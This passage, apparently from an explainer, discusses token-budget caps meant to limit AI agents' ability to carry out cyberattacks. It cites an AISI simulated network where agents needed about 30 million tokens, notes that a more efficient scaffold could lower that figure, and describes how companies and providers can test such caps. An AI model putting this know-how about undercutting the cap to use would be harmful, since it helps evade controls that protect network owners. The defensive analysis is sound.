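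The 30-million-token minimum could be too high or too low for a real attack. The scaffold can raise or lower the number of tokens needed, so an attacker with a more efficient one might use fewer than AISI's agents did. But The Last Ones has no active defenders, and an attack on a well-defended network might take many more.

High benchmark scores don't guarantee success at work. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported testing six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. The results don't show whether a larger budget would have helped.

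A company can check its estimate by running a sample of its own tasks with and without the cap. With fifty tasks, it could detect a loss of 20 percentage points but not a loss of 2. A provider can't test its cap on real attacks, so it has to use simulated ones. It should set the cap well below the smallest budget with which any agent has succeeded and repeat the measurement whenever a more capable model comes out.
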